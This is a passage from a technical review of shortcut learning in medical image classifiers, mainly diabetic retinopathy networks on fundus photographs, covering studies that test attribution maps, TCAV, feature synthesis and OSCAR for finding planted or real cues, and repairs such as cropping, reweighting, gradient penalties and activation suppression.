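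This experiment tested whether networks rely on a marker, but not whether an attribution map or a synthetic image would have led anyone to discover it. Published studies that test this on fundus photographs are hard to find.

The closest retinal test uses scans from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images the layers of the retina with reflected light, and from a related technique that maps blood flow. In *Interpretable Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis based on Biomarker Activation Map*, Zang, Hormel and colleagues (2022) added five rectangles to every scan that showed referable DR. A network trained on the resulting dataset reached 100% accuracy. They then trained a generator to alter the scans until the network classified them as non-referable, and mapped the difference between each scan and its altered version. In their example, the map highlighted only the rectangles.

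This is about as easy as such a test can be, because the rectangles were in every diseased scan and no healthy one. The network could classify the scans from the rectangles alone, and the generator only had to remove them. Zang and colleagues also give only one example, not a success rate over many scans.

### Tags, stripes and blur

The most direct comparison between confirming a suspected shortcut and discovering an unknown one is *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022). They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, classify knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background, each in one class only. The tag, for example, appeared on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

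To check whether a network relied on a cue, they took images that lacked the cue and that the network had not assigned to the class linked with it. They then added the cue and counted how many images moved to that class. They called the network "spurious" if more than 85% moved, and "normal" if fewer than 10% moved for every cue and class.

They then compared attribution maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rough guide, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ideal map for a spurious network highlights only the tag. One of the four methods, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over many noisy copies of an image. For hand X-rays, the results were:

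| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The confirmation scores in the top row look reasonably good, but the middle row shows that the maps also resembled the ideal map when the network did not rely on the tag. On hand X-rays, the plain gradient scored only 0.09 higher for the spurious network than for the normal one. On dog pictures, it scored lower for the spurious network (0.71) than for the normal one (0.76). A highlighted tag is therefore only weak evidence that the network relies on it. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation separated the two networks better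 on hand X-rays, by about 0.2, but by only 0.02 and 0.07 on dog pictures.

The bottom row shows whether the methods could help an auditor discover the tag. An auditor who doesn't know about it may have only untagged images, so Adebayo and colleagues measured whether the spurious network's maps looked different from a normal network's on those images. They conclude that the methods would not alert the auditor. The scores don't establish this for three of the methods, because 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity by their own guide, so the maps did differ. But two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much, and an auditor with only one network would have nothing to compare it with. Even an auditor who noticed a difference could not have worked out from an untagged hand that a tag caused it.

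*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports a more favourable result on the same question. It measures how much information explanations contain about whether a network depends on a planted artefact, and finds that they often contain a lot, but in forms that people often cannot perceive. A program might therefore detect a shortcut from maps that look normal to a person, but it would first need to train on example maps from networks with and without shortcuts.

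Background blur was harder to detect than the tag or the stripes. All four attribution methods did poorly at showing that a network relied on it, even when the researchers knew where to look. A map can highlight the area inside a tag's outline, but blur is partly an absence of detail. This is discouraging for DR, where slight differences in focus or sharpness can identify a camera.

The researchers also tested TCAV, a method that starts with a set of images that share a concept, such as a tag. It finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to this concept, then measures how often a small move in that direction raises the score for a class. TCAV identified the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but it struggled with blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the attribution maps, but it can only test concepts that someone supplies.

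### What people did with the explanations

Similarity scores don't show whether a person would notice the problem, so Adebayo and colleagues ran a study with 200 participants. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues and did not warn the rest. These are the median ratings:

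| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Of the explanations, only TCAV led the participants to reject the spurious network, and only when they had received a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for discovering an unknown cue.

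The explanations did make some difference. Even without a warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the normal network a median rating of 4 and the spurious one a median of 3. A rating of 3 is neutral, so they may have sensed a problem without being sure enough to reject the network. In a real audit, that could be enough to prompt an auditor to edit the suspicious feature. But a one-point drop on a five-point scale doesn't show that participants had identified the cue. Ophthalmologists looking at fundus photographs might do better or worse than people looking at pictures of dogs, because they know what should be there.

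### Why a highlighted mark can mislead

The false alarms in the X-ray study suggest that a visible mark can attract attribution whether or not the network has learned to associate it with a class. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested this with photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, a translucent watermark covered the same place in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In another, it appeared in half of each, so it did not help distinguish dogs from cats. A third had no watermarks.

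The network trained on the uneven set learned the shortcut. Its AUC was 0.92 when the watermark followed the same pattern in testing, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The network trained on the even set had an AUC of about 0.89 on all three kinds of test images.

Clark and colleagues then divided the average attribution inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 1 means that the area received attribution in proportion to its size. When the watermark was present, all five methods they tried, including Integrated Gradients, produced ratios well above 1, whichever set the network had been trained on. The presence of the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training explained at most 3%.

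The maps resembled the output of an edge detector. When the researchers reversed the brightness scale, so that bright pixels had small values, the watermark received much less attribution. Methods such as Integrated Gradients multiply gradients by each pixel's distance from the baseline, which would help explain the drop. The researchers also changed the lightness of whole images, and report that the results support the same interpretation.

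Two details make the result less damaging than it appears. Clark and colleagues took the absolute values of the attributions, and signed maps might have separated the networks better. Some of the highlighting may also have been justified, because the watermark affected the output even of the network trained without watermarks. That network had an AUC of 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.85 on pictures with the uneven watermarks. A network trained on the even set might also use the watermark in its calculations, to subtract it from the fur underneath.

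A map can correctly show that a mark affects the network's calculation, but an auditor can still be wrong to conclude that the network has learned the mark as a sign of disease. The dust spots in IDRiD may be an example, because the network whose maps highlighted them had not trained on IDRiD. To find out whether a network has learned a mark as a sign of disease, an auditor has to edit the mark and check whether the grade changes in a consistent direction.

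Attribution methods also had trouble with a simple local mark in a larger comparison, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. Casper, Li and colleagues planted patches, such as a smiley face, in everyday photographs. They applied 16 attribution methods to two networks, using images that contained a patch, and measured how well each map matched the patch's position. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector, which ignores the network. Because every image contained the patch, this tested the easier task of confirming a shortcut.

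### Reconstructing a cue from the network alone

The same researchers also tested whether the methods could find a cue without any images that contain it, where feature visualisation should have an advantage. They planted 12 cues in a network that recognises 1,000 classes of object. They call these cues trojans because each makes the network give a particular wrong answer.

| Type of cue | Examples | How often it produced the wrong answer |
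|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the image | Smiley face, clownfish, green star | 92–98% |
| A texture applied to the whole image | Jaguar, elephant skin, wood grain | 82–100% |
| An object already in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich | 31–43% |

The network learned these associations from very few examples. For each patch or texture, the researchers altered about one training image in 3,000, and for each natural object they relabelled about one in 1,500. A network could therefore learn a shortcut from a leak that affects only a small share of a DR dataset.

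The researchers tested seven existing methods for synthesising images. Four were versions of activation maximisation, which made images that raised either the network's output for the wrong class or the activity of the internal units that contributed most to it. The other three made a patch that pushed the network towards the wrong class when pasted into ordinary photographs. The most successful of these, robust feature-level adversaries, adjusts the internal values of an image generator instead of the pixels, so the patch tends to look like an object rather than noise. For every method, the researchers made 100 images and used the 10 that best met the method's own objective.

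People then looked at the synthetic images and chose which of eight pictures they resembled. Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis is much more practical than attribution for finding bugs, but still has a lot of room for improvement. Geirhos and colleagues question whether a synthetic image shows how a network handles real photographs. That concern matters less here, for a patch that has been shown to change the predictions on real photographs.

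But choosing from eight pictures is easier than discovering a cue. A random guess would be right one time in eight, and a vague shape with prongs is enough to choose a fork over an apple. Someone auditing a DR classifier would have no list of possible answers. The researchers also knew which of the 1,000 classes to examine. This matters little for DR, because an auditor can repeat the synthesis for all five grades.

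### Cues that people cannot recognise

Some cues have no name because people cannot see them. For instance, a network can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or a brain scan in ways that are hard for a clinician to identify. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method for such cues. It compares attribution maps from three networks, so nobody has to recognise the cue in a single map.

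Suppose researchers suspect that a DR network uses traces of the camera, but don't know where in the photograph those traces are. The test network is the one they want to audit. They train a balanced network for the same task on photographs in which the camera doesn't predict DR. They also train a camera network on the balanced photographs to tell the cameras apart. OSCAR then works as follows:

1. Make an attribution map of every test photograph for each of the three networks.
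2. Divide each map into the same regions, average the attribution within each region, and rank the regions from 1 (highest) downwards.
3. Take each region's median rank over all the photographs. Each network now has one list of ranks.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts the test network's ranks from the balanced network's, and keep the errors, or residuals. Do the same for the camera network.
5. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of residuals.

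If t_r and c_r are the residuals of the test and camera networks for region r, the result is the partial correlation

ρ = Σ t_r c_r ÷ √(Σ t_r² × Σ c_r²)

It is positive if the test network departs from the balanced network in the same regions and directions as the camera network does. Here is an invented example with five regions:

| Region | Balanced rank | Test rank | Camera rank | Test residual | Camera residual | Product |
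|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macula | 1 | 2 | 4 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Upper vessels | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower vessels | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1.0 | −1 | −1.0 |
| Border | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2.4 | −2 | 4.8 |
| Optic disc | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.2 | 2 | 2.4 |

The products of the residuals add up to 6.0, and the squared residuals add up to 8.4 for the test network and 10 for the camera network, so the partial correlation is 6.0/√(8.4 × 10), or about 0.65. The border contributes most because the test and camera networks both rank it first, while the balanced network ranks it fourth.

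OSCAR maps each region's contribution, but a positive contribution doesn't always mean that the network uses the region. In this example, the optic disc contributes 2.4 even though it ranks last in all three networks, because agreement that a region is unimportant also counts. An auditor should check the ranks before covering or editing a region.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR by controlling how often two real attributes occurred together, without adding anything to the images. In the most biased training set for detecting fluid around the lungs, 4,975 chest X-rays came from women with fluid and 4,975 from men without it. The only exceptions were 25 X-rays from women without fluid and 25 from men with it. The partial correlation with the sex network was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another, and it fell towards zero as the researchers raised the share of exceptions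 to 40%. In brain scans, where they linked sex with Alzheimer's disease, the correlation was 0.89 in the most biased set.

Subtracting the balanced network's ranks was necessary because, in the chest X-rays, the plain correlation between the test and sex networks barely changed as the shortcut weakened.

The contributions were spread across the chest X-rays. The researchers suggest that shadows from breast tissue could be part of the reason, but warn that the networks may not work this way. In face photographs, where they linked hair colour with gender, the contributions were concentrated on the lower face. OSCAR can therefore give some idea of whether a cue is local or diffuse.

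The method still requires someone to suspect an attribute and have labels for it. It can show where traces of the camera matter without anyone knowing what they look like, but it would not identify the camera as a possible shortcut. The images also have to be aligned, which for fundus photographs would mean at least mirroring the left eyes so that the optic disc is always on the same side. If a network used a colour cast equally across the whole image, the method would not rank any region above another.

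The statistical test may also overstate the significance of the correlations. Achara and colleagues shuffle the regions 10,000 times to see how large a correlation chance could produce. But they mostly use Grad-CAM, which with ResNet-50 computes only 49 values for a 224 by 224 image and then enlarges the heatmap. Neighbouring regions often share these values, so the regions are not independent, and chance could produce large correlations more often than it does in the shuffled data.

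### Results by type of cue

The planted cues differ in ways that matter for retinal photographs:

| Cue | Attribution maps | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Visible local mark, such as a tag or patch | Often highlight it, including for networks that do not rely on it | TCAV can confirm a tag. Synthesis can sometimes suggest an unknown patch |
| Mark outside the retina | Not tested in the fundus experiment | Reversing the marker's pattern reveals reliance |
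| Blurred background | Struggle even if the auditor knows about it | TCAV also struggles |
| Cue that people cannot see | Hard to interpret one at a time | OSCAR can locate it if the attribute has labels |

The results for local marks probably overstate how well the methods would find dust. The patches in everyday photographs were 64 by 64 pixels in 224 by 224 images, or about 8% of the image. A microaneurysm five pixels wide covers roughly 0.005% of a 672 by 672 photograph, a share more than a thousand times smaller. If most attribution methods struggle to beat an edge detector at finding the patch, there is little reason to expect them to find a dust spot that size.

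The experiments leave a larger gap for colour casts. The closest shortcuts in them are blurred backgrounds and whole-image textures, but a cast leaves every edge in place. An auditor who suspects a colour cast would do better to edit the colours than to rely on any of these methods.

### Whether planted cues are too crude

Planted cues, such as five rectangles on every diseased scan, are usually brighter, more regular and more closely tied to the label than real leaks. A network that has learned such a cue may rely on it almost completely, whereas a real DR classifier would probably combine a faint leak with lesions. A method that finds a planted cue could therefore miss a real leak.

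This casts more doubt on the successes than on the failures. A method that can't reliably distinguish a network that relies on a large hospital tag from one that doesn't is unlikely to do better with a fainter tag. One exception is a notch, which tends to appear at the same place on the border, whereas Casper and colleagues pasted their patches at random positions. Averaging the maps of many photographs could reveal the notch but would blur the patches.

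Planted cues give researchers a known answer to check a map against. Without one, they may count a map of an ordinary DR network as a success when it highlights the border, because they already suspected the border, and they may conclude that there is no leak when it highlights only lesions, but neither conclusion tests whether the map is right.

Some experiments use more realistic cues while keeping the correct answer known. Achara and colleagues changed only which real images went into the training set. Casper and colleagues relabelled photographs that already contained a fork, and the network relied on those cues much less than on the patches. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a study that includes skin images, varies how strongly a planted microscope artefact predicts the diagnosis. It then adds a timestamp to some of the same images, raising the correlation between the two artefacts from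 0.32 to 0.95. This tests whether a method attributes the effect of one artefact to the other. Retinal photographs have the same problem, since a notch and a colour cast may come from the same camera.

A similar experiment on fundus photographs could use the notches already in EyePACS. Researchers could choose training sets in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the photographs with a notch show referable DR, while keeping the overall rate of disease the same. They would train several networks on each set and test whether each network relies on the notch by adding and removing it, perhaps using a generator such as FastDiME to make realistic edits. Ophthalmologists who had not been told about the notch would then study the maps and synthetic images and write down anything suspicious. Some would name the notch even for networks trained on the 50% set, so researchers would calculate the detection rate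 by subtracting the rate for those networks from the rate for the other networks.

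## Repairing a classifier after a shortcut is found

Once edited photographs have confirmed that a DR classifier uses a notch at the border, the most direct repair is to remove the notch from the training photographs so that the network cannot learn it. Other repairs leave the notch in place and change the training, the network's internal features or its design to reduce the notch's effect on the grade.

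### Changing the training data

Contamination is the simplest problem to repair. The developers split the dataset again by patient, train a new network and report its score. Retesting the old network on the new split doesn't help, because it has already trained on some of the new test patients.

Uniform cropping removes data leaks caused by image shape. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, fitted a circle to each retina, cropped the photograph to a square around it and resized the result to 512 by 512 pixels. This hides the original proportions without turning the retina into an oval, but the original resolution still affects sharpness. Shrinking every photograph to the lowest resolution first would remove that difference, but it would also erase microaneurysms, so leaving out the lowest-resolution photographs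 is probably better.

An automatic filter also removed poor photographs, keeping 45,923 of the 88,702 in EyePACS. About 73% of the remaining photographs show no DR, almost the same share as in the competition's training set, so the filter did not noticeably change the overall mix of grades. It could still have changed the mix within a single clinic. A clinic that uses the classifier would need the same filter, because the classifier was not trained on photographs that the filter would remove.

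The next option is to cover the artefact. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a test on X-rays of the arm and hand, many of which carry printed letters that identify the radiographer or the side of the body. Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and collaborators used 40,561 X-rays to train three networks to recognise abnormalities: one on the original images, one on images with a black box over the label, and one on the labels alone.

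| Training images | AUC | What 500 heatmaps mainly highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.844 | The label in 89% |
| Label covered | 0.857 | Bones and other anatomy in 91% |
| Label only | 0.638 | – |

The label-only network shows that the labels contained information about the diagnosis. The change in the heatmaps is limited evidence, because a network can't use letters that have been covered. The AUC is better evidence. Removing a cue that helps on the test set would normally lower the AUC, but here it rose slightly, so the anatomy was evidently enough for the classification. The position and size of each box may still indicate which kind of label is underneath. Training a fourth network on the boxes alone would test this.

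For fundus photographs, the equivalent is to black out everything beyond a circle slightly smaller than the retina in every photograph. This removes notches, but also a thin ring of retina. The developers need to check the result, because the repair can fail depending on how the program finds the retina. In the planted-marker experiment on fundus photographs, one mask removed a white marker in the corner, but a simpler mask left it in. Spots inside the retina are harder to remove, since a program that paints over dust may also paint over microaneurysms.

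If the cue cannot be removed, the developers can break its link with the disease by balancing the grades within each camera. Clinic A in the earlier example had 700 diseased and 300 healthy photographs, and clinic B had 200 and 800. Keeping 300 of each from A and 200 of each from B makes the clinic useless as a predictor, but it discards half the data. Weighting keeps all the photographs. Each one counts in training by

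weight = (share of its clinic × share of its grade) ÷ share of that clinic and grade together

| Group | Photographs | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, diseased | 700 | 0.64 | 450 |
| A, healthy | 300 | 1.83 | 550 |
| B, diseased | 200 | 2.25 | 450 |
| B, healthy | 800 | 0.69 | 550 |

After weighting, diseased photographs make up 45% of each clinic's total weight, and the clinic rule is right only as often as chance. The 200 diseased photographs from B now each count more than twice, so the network may memorise them. The problem is worse with five grades, because a clinic with only three proliferative cases would need very large weights for them. Balancing by camera also doesn't remove other leaks. If one camera's operator sees only the sickest patients, that operator's habits can still predict the grade.

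A developer can check all these repairs by repeating the tests that revealed the leak. After cropping, for example, a network given only the border should no longer be able to predict the grade.

### Penalising the gradient at the shortcut

Sometimes the developers can mark a cue but don't want to alter the photographs. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to training that discourages the network from responding to marked pixels. Training minimises

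−Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of error, where y_nk is 1 if photograph n has grade k and 0 otherwise, and p_nk is the network's probability for that grade. The second term, which is new, grows when the network's probabilities are sensitive to pixel values that someone has marked as irrelevant. A_nd is 1 if pixel value d of photograph n is marked and 0 otherwise. The third term is an ordinary penalty on large weights θ.

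A model with two features shows the effect. Let L be +1 for an eye with lesions and −1 for one without, and let N be +1 for a photograph with a notch and −1 for one without. In the training data, every diseased eye has a notch and no healthy eye does. The logit is

S = aL + bN

Because L and N always match, the cross-entropy depends only on a + b. A model with a = 3 and b = 4 and a model with a = 7 and b = 0 both give every diseased eye a logit of 7, which is a 99.9% probability of disease. The usual penalty on squared weights is lower for the model that uses the notch (3² + 4² = 25) than for the one that doesn't (7² = 49).

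Suppose the developers mark the notch. With two classes, the gradient in the second term is b(1 − 2p), so its square is about 16 for the model with b = 4 and zero for the one with b = 0. If λ₁ is 0.1, the notch adds about 1.6 to the first model's loss on each photograph, compared with a cross-entropy of about 0.001. Training therefore shifts the weight from the notch to the lesions. A diseased eye without a notch used to get a logit of 3 − 4 = −1, or a 27% chance of disease, and now gets a logit of 7.

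Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty correctly classified 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images. When the squares were marked and the penalty applied, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same kind of network reaches on normal digits.

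Developers usually tune settings like λ₁ on validation images, but those images contain the same shortcut, so the network that uses it most may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about the same size. If λ₁ is far too large, the network does no better than guessing.

The developers don't have to mark every image. In a toy dataset of coloured squares, Ross and colleagues made a network switch from one rule to another by marking about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included marked images, 50 were enough. A spot on a camera's lens appears in the same place in every fundus photograph, so one mask per camera might be enough. But the penalty would also discourage the network from using any lesion that lies under the mask.

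The method can't repair a colour cast because the cast covers every pixel. The mask would have to cover the whole image, so the penalty would discourage the classifier from using haemorrhages as much as from using the tint.

Ross and colleagues also propose a version for when nobody knows what to mark. It trains one network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients, trains another with a penalty on gradients at those pixels, and so on. An expert then chooses among the networks. On the digits, the second network matched normal performance, but some networks in later rounds went back to using the grey squares. For DR, the expert's choice is essential because the first network's largest gradients might well be on lesions, and penalising those would push the next network towards shortcuts.

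### Training heatmaps to match a mask

Developers can also train a classifier to keep its heatmaps within the right organ. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee et al., 2026) does this for a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, another lung infection, viral pneumonia and normal. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the classifier's heatmaps from outlines of the lungs. The classifier trains on its usual error plus half of a penalty that is large when the discriminator correctly distinguishes its heatmap from a lung outline. The discriminator is needed only in training, so the finished classifier runs as before.

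The table gives the results for three network designs. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Network | F1, ordinary → guided | Share of heatmap outside the lungs | Predictions that change when the image is rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v1 | 0.849 → 0.869 | 36% → 31% | 14.0% → 12.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.878 → 0.909 | 34% → 28.5% | 12.5% → 10.5% |
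| DenseNet-121 | 0.898 → 0.926 | 32.5% → 27% | 11.8% → 9.8% |

Six other networks improved by similar amounts, but about a quarter of the heatmap still lay outside the lungs. The fall in that share can't show that the networks rely less on the background, because training rewarded lowering it. Changing the background while leaving the lungs alone would test this directly.

The improvement in F1 is more interesting, but the way Batchuluun and colleagues prepared the data weakens the evidence for it. They brought each class up to 5,000 images by adding flipped, rotated, blurred or brightened copies before splitting the data. Only 1,345 of the viral pneumonia images were originals, so 73% were copies. An X-ray could therefore be in the training set and its rotated copy in the test set. This affects both kinds of training, so it may not explain the difference between them, but it makes the scores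 a poor guide to performance on new patients. The confusion matrices also cover 2,000 test images, although the text gives 9,000. The researchers acknowledge that they used only one dataset and that some errors occurred when the heatmap had become too narrow and missed part of the lung.

A version for diabetic retinopathy would need a different mask. A mask of the whole retina would discourage the classifier from using the image corners, but not from using dust or glare inside the outline. A mask of only the lesions would be stricter, but a healthy eye has no lesions, so its mask would be empty. The method rescales every heatmap to run from 0 to 1, so even a healthy eye's heatmap has a brightest spot and cannot match an empty mask.

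### Suppressing a direction inside the network

A colour cast has no outline, but it may still change the network's internal activations in a recognisable way. The Reveal2Revise repair procedure uses this effect. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) extended the procedure and tested it on four medical datasets.

The procedure starts by looking for photographs that the network handles in an unusual way. One method groups similar attribution maps so that a person can inspect each group. This works well for a cue that stays in one place, such as the black circle that a microscope leaves around a skin lesion. Rulers lay at different places and angles, so their maps did not form a group until the researchers compared how much each internal feature contributed to the score instead of comparing pixels. An expert has to decide whether an unusual group shows a shortcut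 or a rare but genuine sign of disease. A very common shortcut may not stand out as unusual.

Once there are some examples with the artefact and some without it, a simple classifier finds the direction h in a layer's activations that best separates them. This is the same kind of direction that TCAV uses. For a new image x with activations a(x), the score

s = h · a(x)

is high if the artefact is probably present. People can check the highest-scoring images, correct the labels and fit the direction again. When Pahde and colleagues did this for rulers and pacemakers, some of the highest-scoring images outside the labelled set did contain the artefact, and the original annotators had missed it.

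The simplest way to suppress the artefact is to subtract that direction from the activations whenever the network makes a prediction. If h has length 1, the new activations are

a′ = a − (h · a)h

Suppose a layer has one number for lesions and one for a colour cast, and a photograph gives a = (3, 2). If the fitted direction is exactly the cast, h = (0, 1), the subtraction gives (3, 0), which removes the cast and keeps the lesion signal. But if the photographs with the cast also tended to have more lesions, the fitted direction might be (0.6, 0.8). Then h · a is 3.4 and the subtraction gives (0.96, −0.72), which removes about two thirds of the lesion signal. Pahde and colleagues call this collateral damage. A "reactive" version limits it by subtracting only for images that seem to contain the artefact. Another version trains the network further with a penalty on its sensitivity to the direction,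 much like the penalty of Ross and colleagues but applied to internal features.

The datasets contained skin photographs, images from inside the gut, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. None contained fundus photographs. The researchers planted a cue in one class of each, then tested the image networks on clean images and on images with the cue added to every class. These are the results of the reactive version for one network design, ResNet50:

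| Images | Planted cue | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, cue in every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Black microscope circle | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Gut | Timestamp | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Chest | Increased brightness | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Pahde and colleagues report that every repair they tried raised accuracy on images with the cue. The skin network still loses 27 points when the circle appears, either because it still uses the circle or because the circle hides part of the lesion. Adding a circle of the same size but a different appearance would help distinguish these explanations.

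Brightness is the closest of these cues to a colour cast. The researchers did not try the pixel penalty on brightness because they considered it impossible to outline. The reactive repair brought accuracy with the cue to within five points of clean accuracy, but a direct measure of sensitivity to the brightness direction was still 0.30, where 0 means none and 0.5 is the maximum. The repair can therefore reduce a classifier's reliance on a whole-image cue, but on this evidence it does not eliminate it.

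### Separating age or camera from disease

Disentanglement tries to represent the disease and an unwanted attribute separately. Fernandes and colleagues applied it to mBRSET, the Brazilian smartphone dataset. Their network turns each photograph into two lists of numbers. It learns to predict referable DR from the first list, to predict an attribute such as age from the second, and to reconstruct the photograph from both. Training also penalises the network if adding noise to one list changes the other when the network processes the reconstructed image. The network uses only the first list to grade DR.

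They removed a different attribute from each of three networks:

| Network | Attribute removed | AUC for referable DR before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | Age | 94% | 87% |
| DINOv2 | Sex | 88% | 90% |
| Swin V2 | Insurance | 91% | 88% |

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt V2 may have relied on age, because its performance fell when they removed that information. But Swin V2's AUC also fell, by three points, even though it could not predict insurance from the photographs at all and so had no insurance information to remove. Rebuilding the network to reconstruct images may therefore have reduced accuracy somewhat by itself. DINOv2's improvement is equally hard to attribute to removing information about sex, which that network could barely predict.

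For ConvNeXt V2, the difference in AUC between patients over 50 and younger patients fell from 4 points to 1, as intended, but the difference between insured and uninsured patients rose from 3 points to 21. The repair may have harmed insured patients, but the test set had only 39 photographs from them, too few to establish this. The three AUCs that Fernandes and colleagues give for this group before the repair (97.14%, 77.14% and 85.71%) are consistent with 4 of the 39 photographs being diseased, although 14 would also fit. If there were 4, moving just one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 25 points.

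Cameras are a more promising target because, in principle, the camera has nothing to do with the disease. In *CauDR*, Wei, Shi and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs from two cameras, where the photographs from one have strong colours and more often show moderate disease. The network may then grade a healthy eye from a third camera as moderate because that camera's colours are also strong. Photographing the same patients with every camera would be the ideal remedy but is impractical, so *CauDR* simulates this in software.

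CauDR represents each photograph as a sum of patterns from broad to fine, identifies the patterns that vary with the camera, and swaps them between photographs. Suppose a photograph of a healthy eye from camera 1 consists of retinal content R₁ and camera effects D₁, and a photograph of a diseased eye from camera 2 consists of R₂ and D₂. Swapping the camera effects gives a healthy eye with camera 2's effects (R₁ with D₂) and a diseased eye with camera 1's effects (R₂ with D₁). Across all four images, each camera's effects appear once with a healthy eye and once with a diseased one, so they no longer predict the disease.

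This works only if the exchanged patterns contain no signs of disease. Broad patterns carry large haemorrhages as well as overall colour, and fine patterns carry microaneurysms as well as sharpness. If the exchange moved a trace of a haemorrhage into a healthy photograph, the network would learn to ignore part of the disease. Wei and colleagues report that CauDR outperformed other methods on a benchmark of four DR datasets, which they grouped by camera so that they could test each method on an unfamiliar camera. That is the right kind of test for this repair, but a higher score could also come from the greater variety of training images, so it would help to change only the colours of test photographs and see whether the grades still change.

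### A network that adds up local evidence

Instead of correcting an existing network, developers can build one whose score is easier to inspect. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, introduced the sparse BagNet for DR. It divides a photograph into overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels and gives each patch a number for the evidence it contains. The logit for a grade is the average of these numbers:

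logit = (1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j A_ij

where A is the N-by-N evidence map. If a map had four patches with values 8, 4, 0 and 0, the logit would be 3, and the first patch would have supplied exactly two thirds of it. Grad-CAM estimates such shares after the fact, but here they are part of the calculation.

An ordinary BagNet produces a cluttered map, in which positive and negative values cancel. The sparse version adds a penalty of λ Σ|A_ij| to the training loss. A map with one patch at 10 and another at −6 has the same total as a map with a single patch at 4, but its penalty is 16λ instead of 4λ, so training removes much of the cancelling. On 15 photographs that an ophthalmologist had annotated, the share of positive patches containing a lesion rose from 22% to 79%. This came with some loss of accuracy. The sparse network's AUC for referable DR was 0.937, compared with 0.960 for a standard ResNet-50,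 and its sensitivity was 75%, compared with 81%.

When trained to give all five grades, the model did badly on advanced disease, misgrading every grade 3 eye and most grade 4 eyes, usually as moderate. Djoumessi and colleagues attribute this to the larger lesions at these grades, which don't fit in a small patch. Averaging across patches may also contribute, because 84 haemorrhages in one quadrant give the same total as 21 in each of the four, although only the second pattern meets the criterion for grade 3. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, since the ordinary BagNet averages in the same way and correctly graded 52% of the grade 3 eyes.

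The group's 2025 study used the network for an easier task, detecting any DR. The network reached an AUC of 0.904 on EyePACS, compared with 0.935 for ResNet-50, and between 0.79 and 0.995 on ten outside datasets. About 95% of the patches it highlighted contained a lesion that at least one of three ophthalmologists had marked, compared with 66% for Guided Backpropagation on ResNet-50.

Djoumessi and colleagues then tested whether the patches help doctors. Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the study, decided whether photographs showed DR. They worked without help from the network, with its prediction, or with its prediction and up to 12 boxes around the patches with the most evidence. Each task had 60 photographs, 20 each from grades 0, 1 and 2, chosen so that the network was right on exactly 75%.

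| Help given | Accuracy, all photographs | Accuracy, grade 1 | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 48% | 15.2 s |
| Prediction | 76% | 62% | 15.9 s |
| Prediction and boxes | 79% | 73% | 11.7 s |

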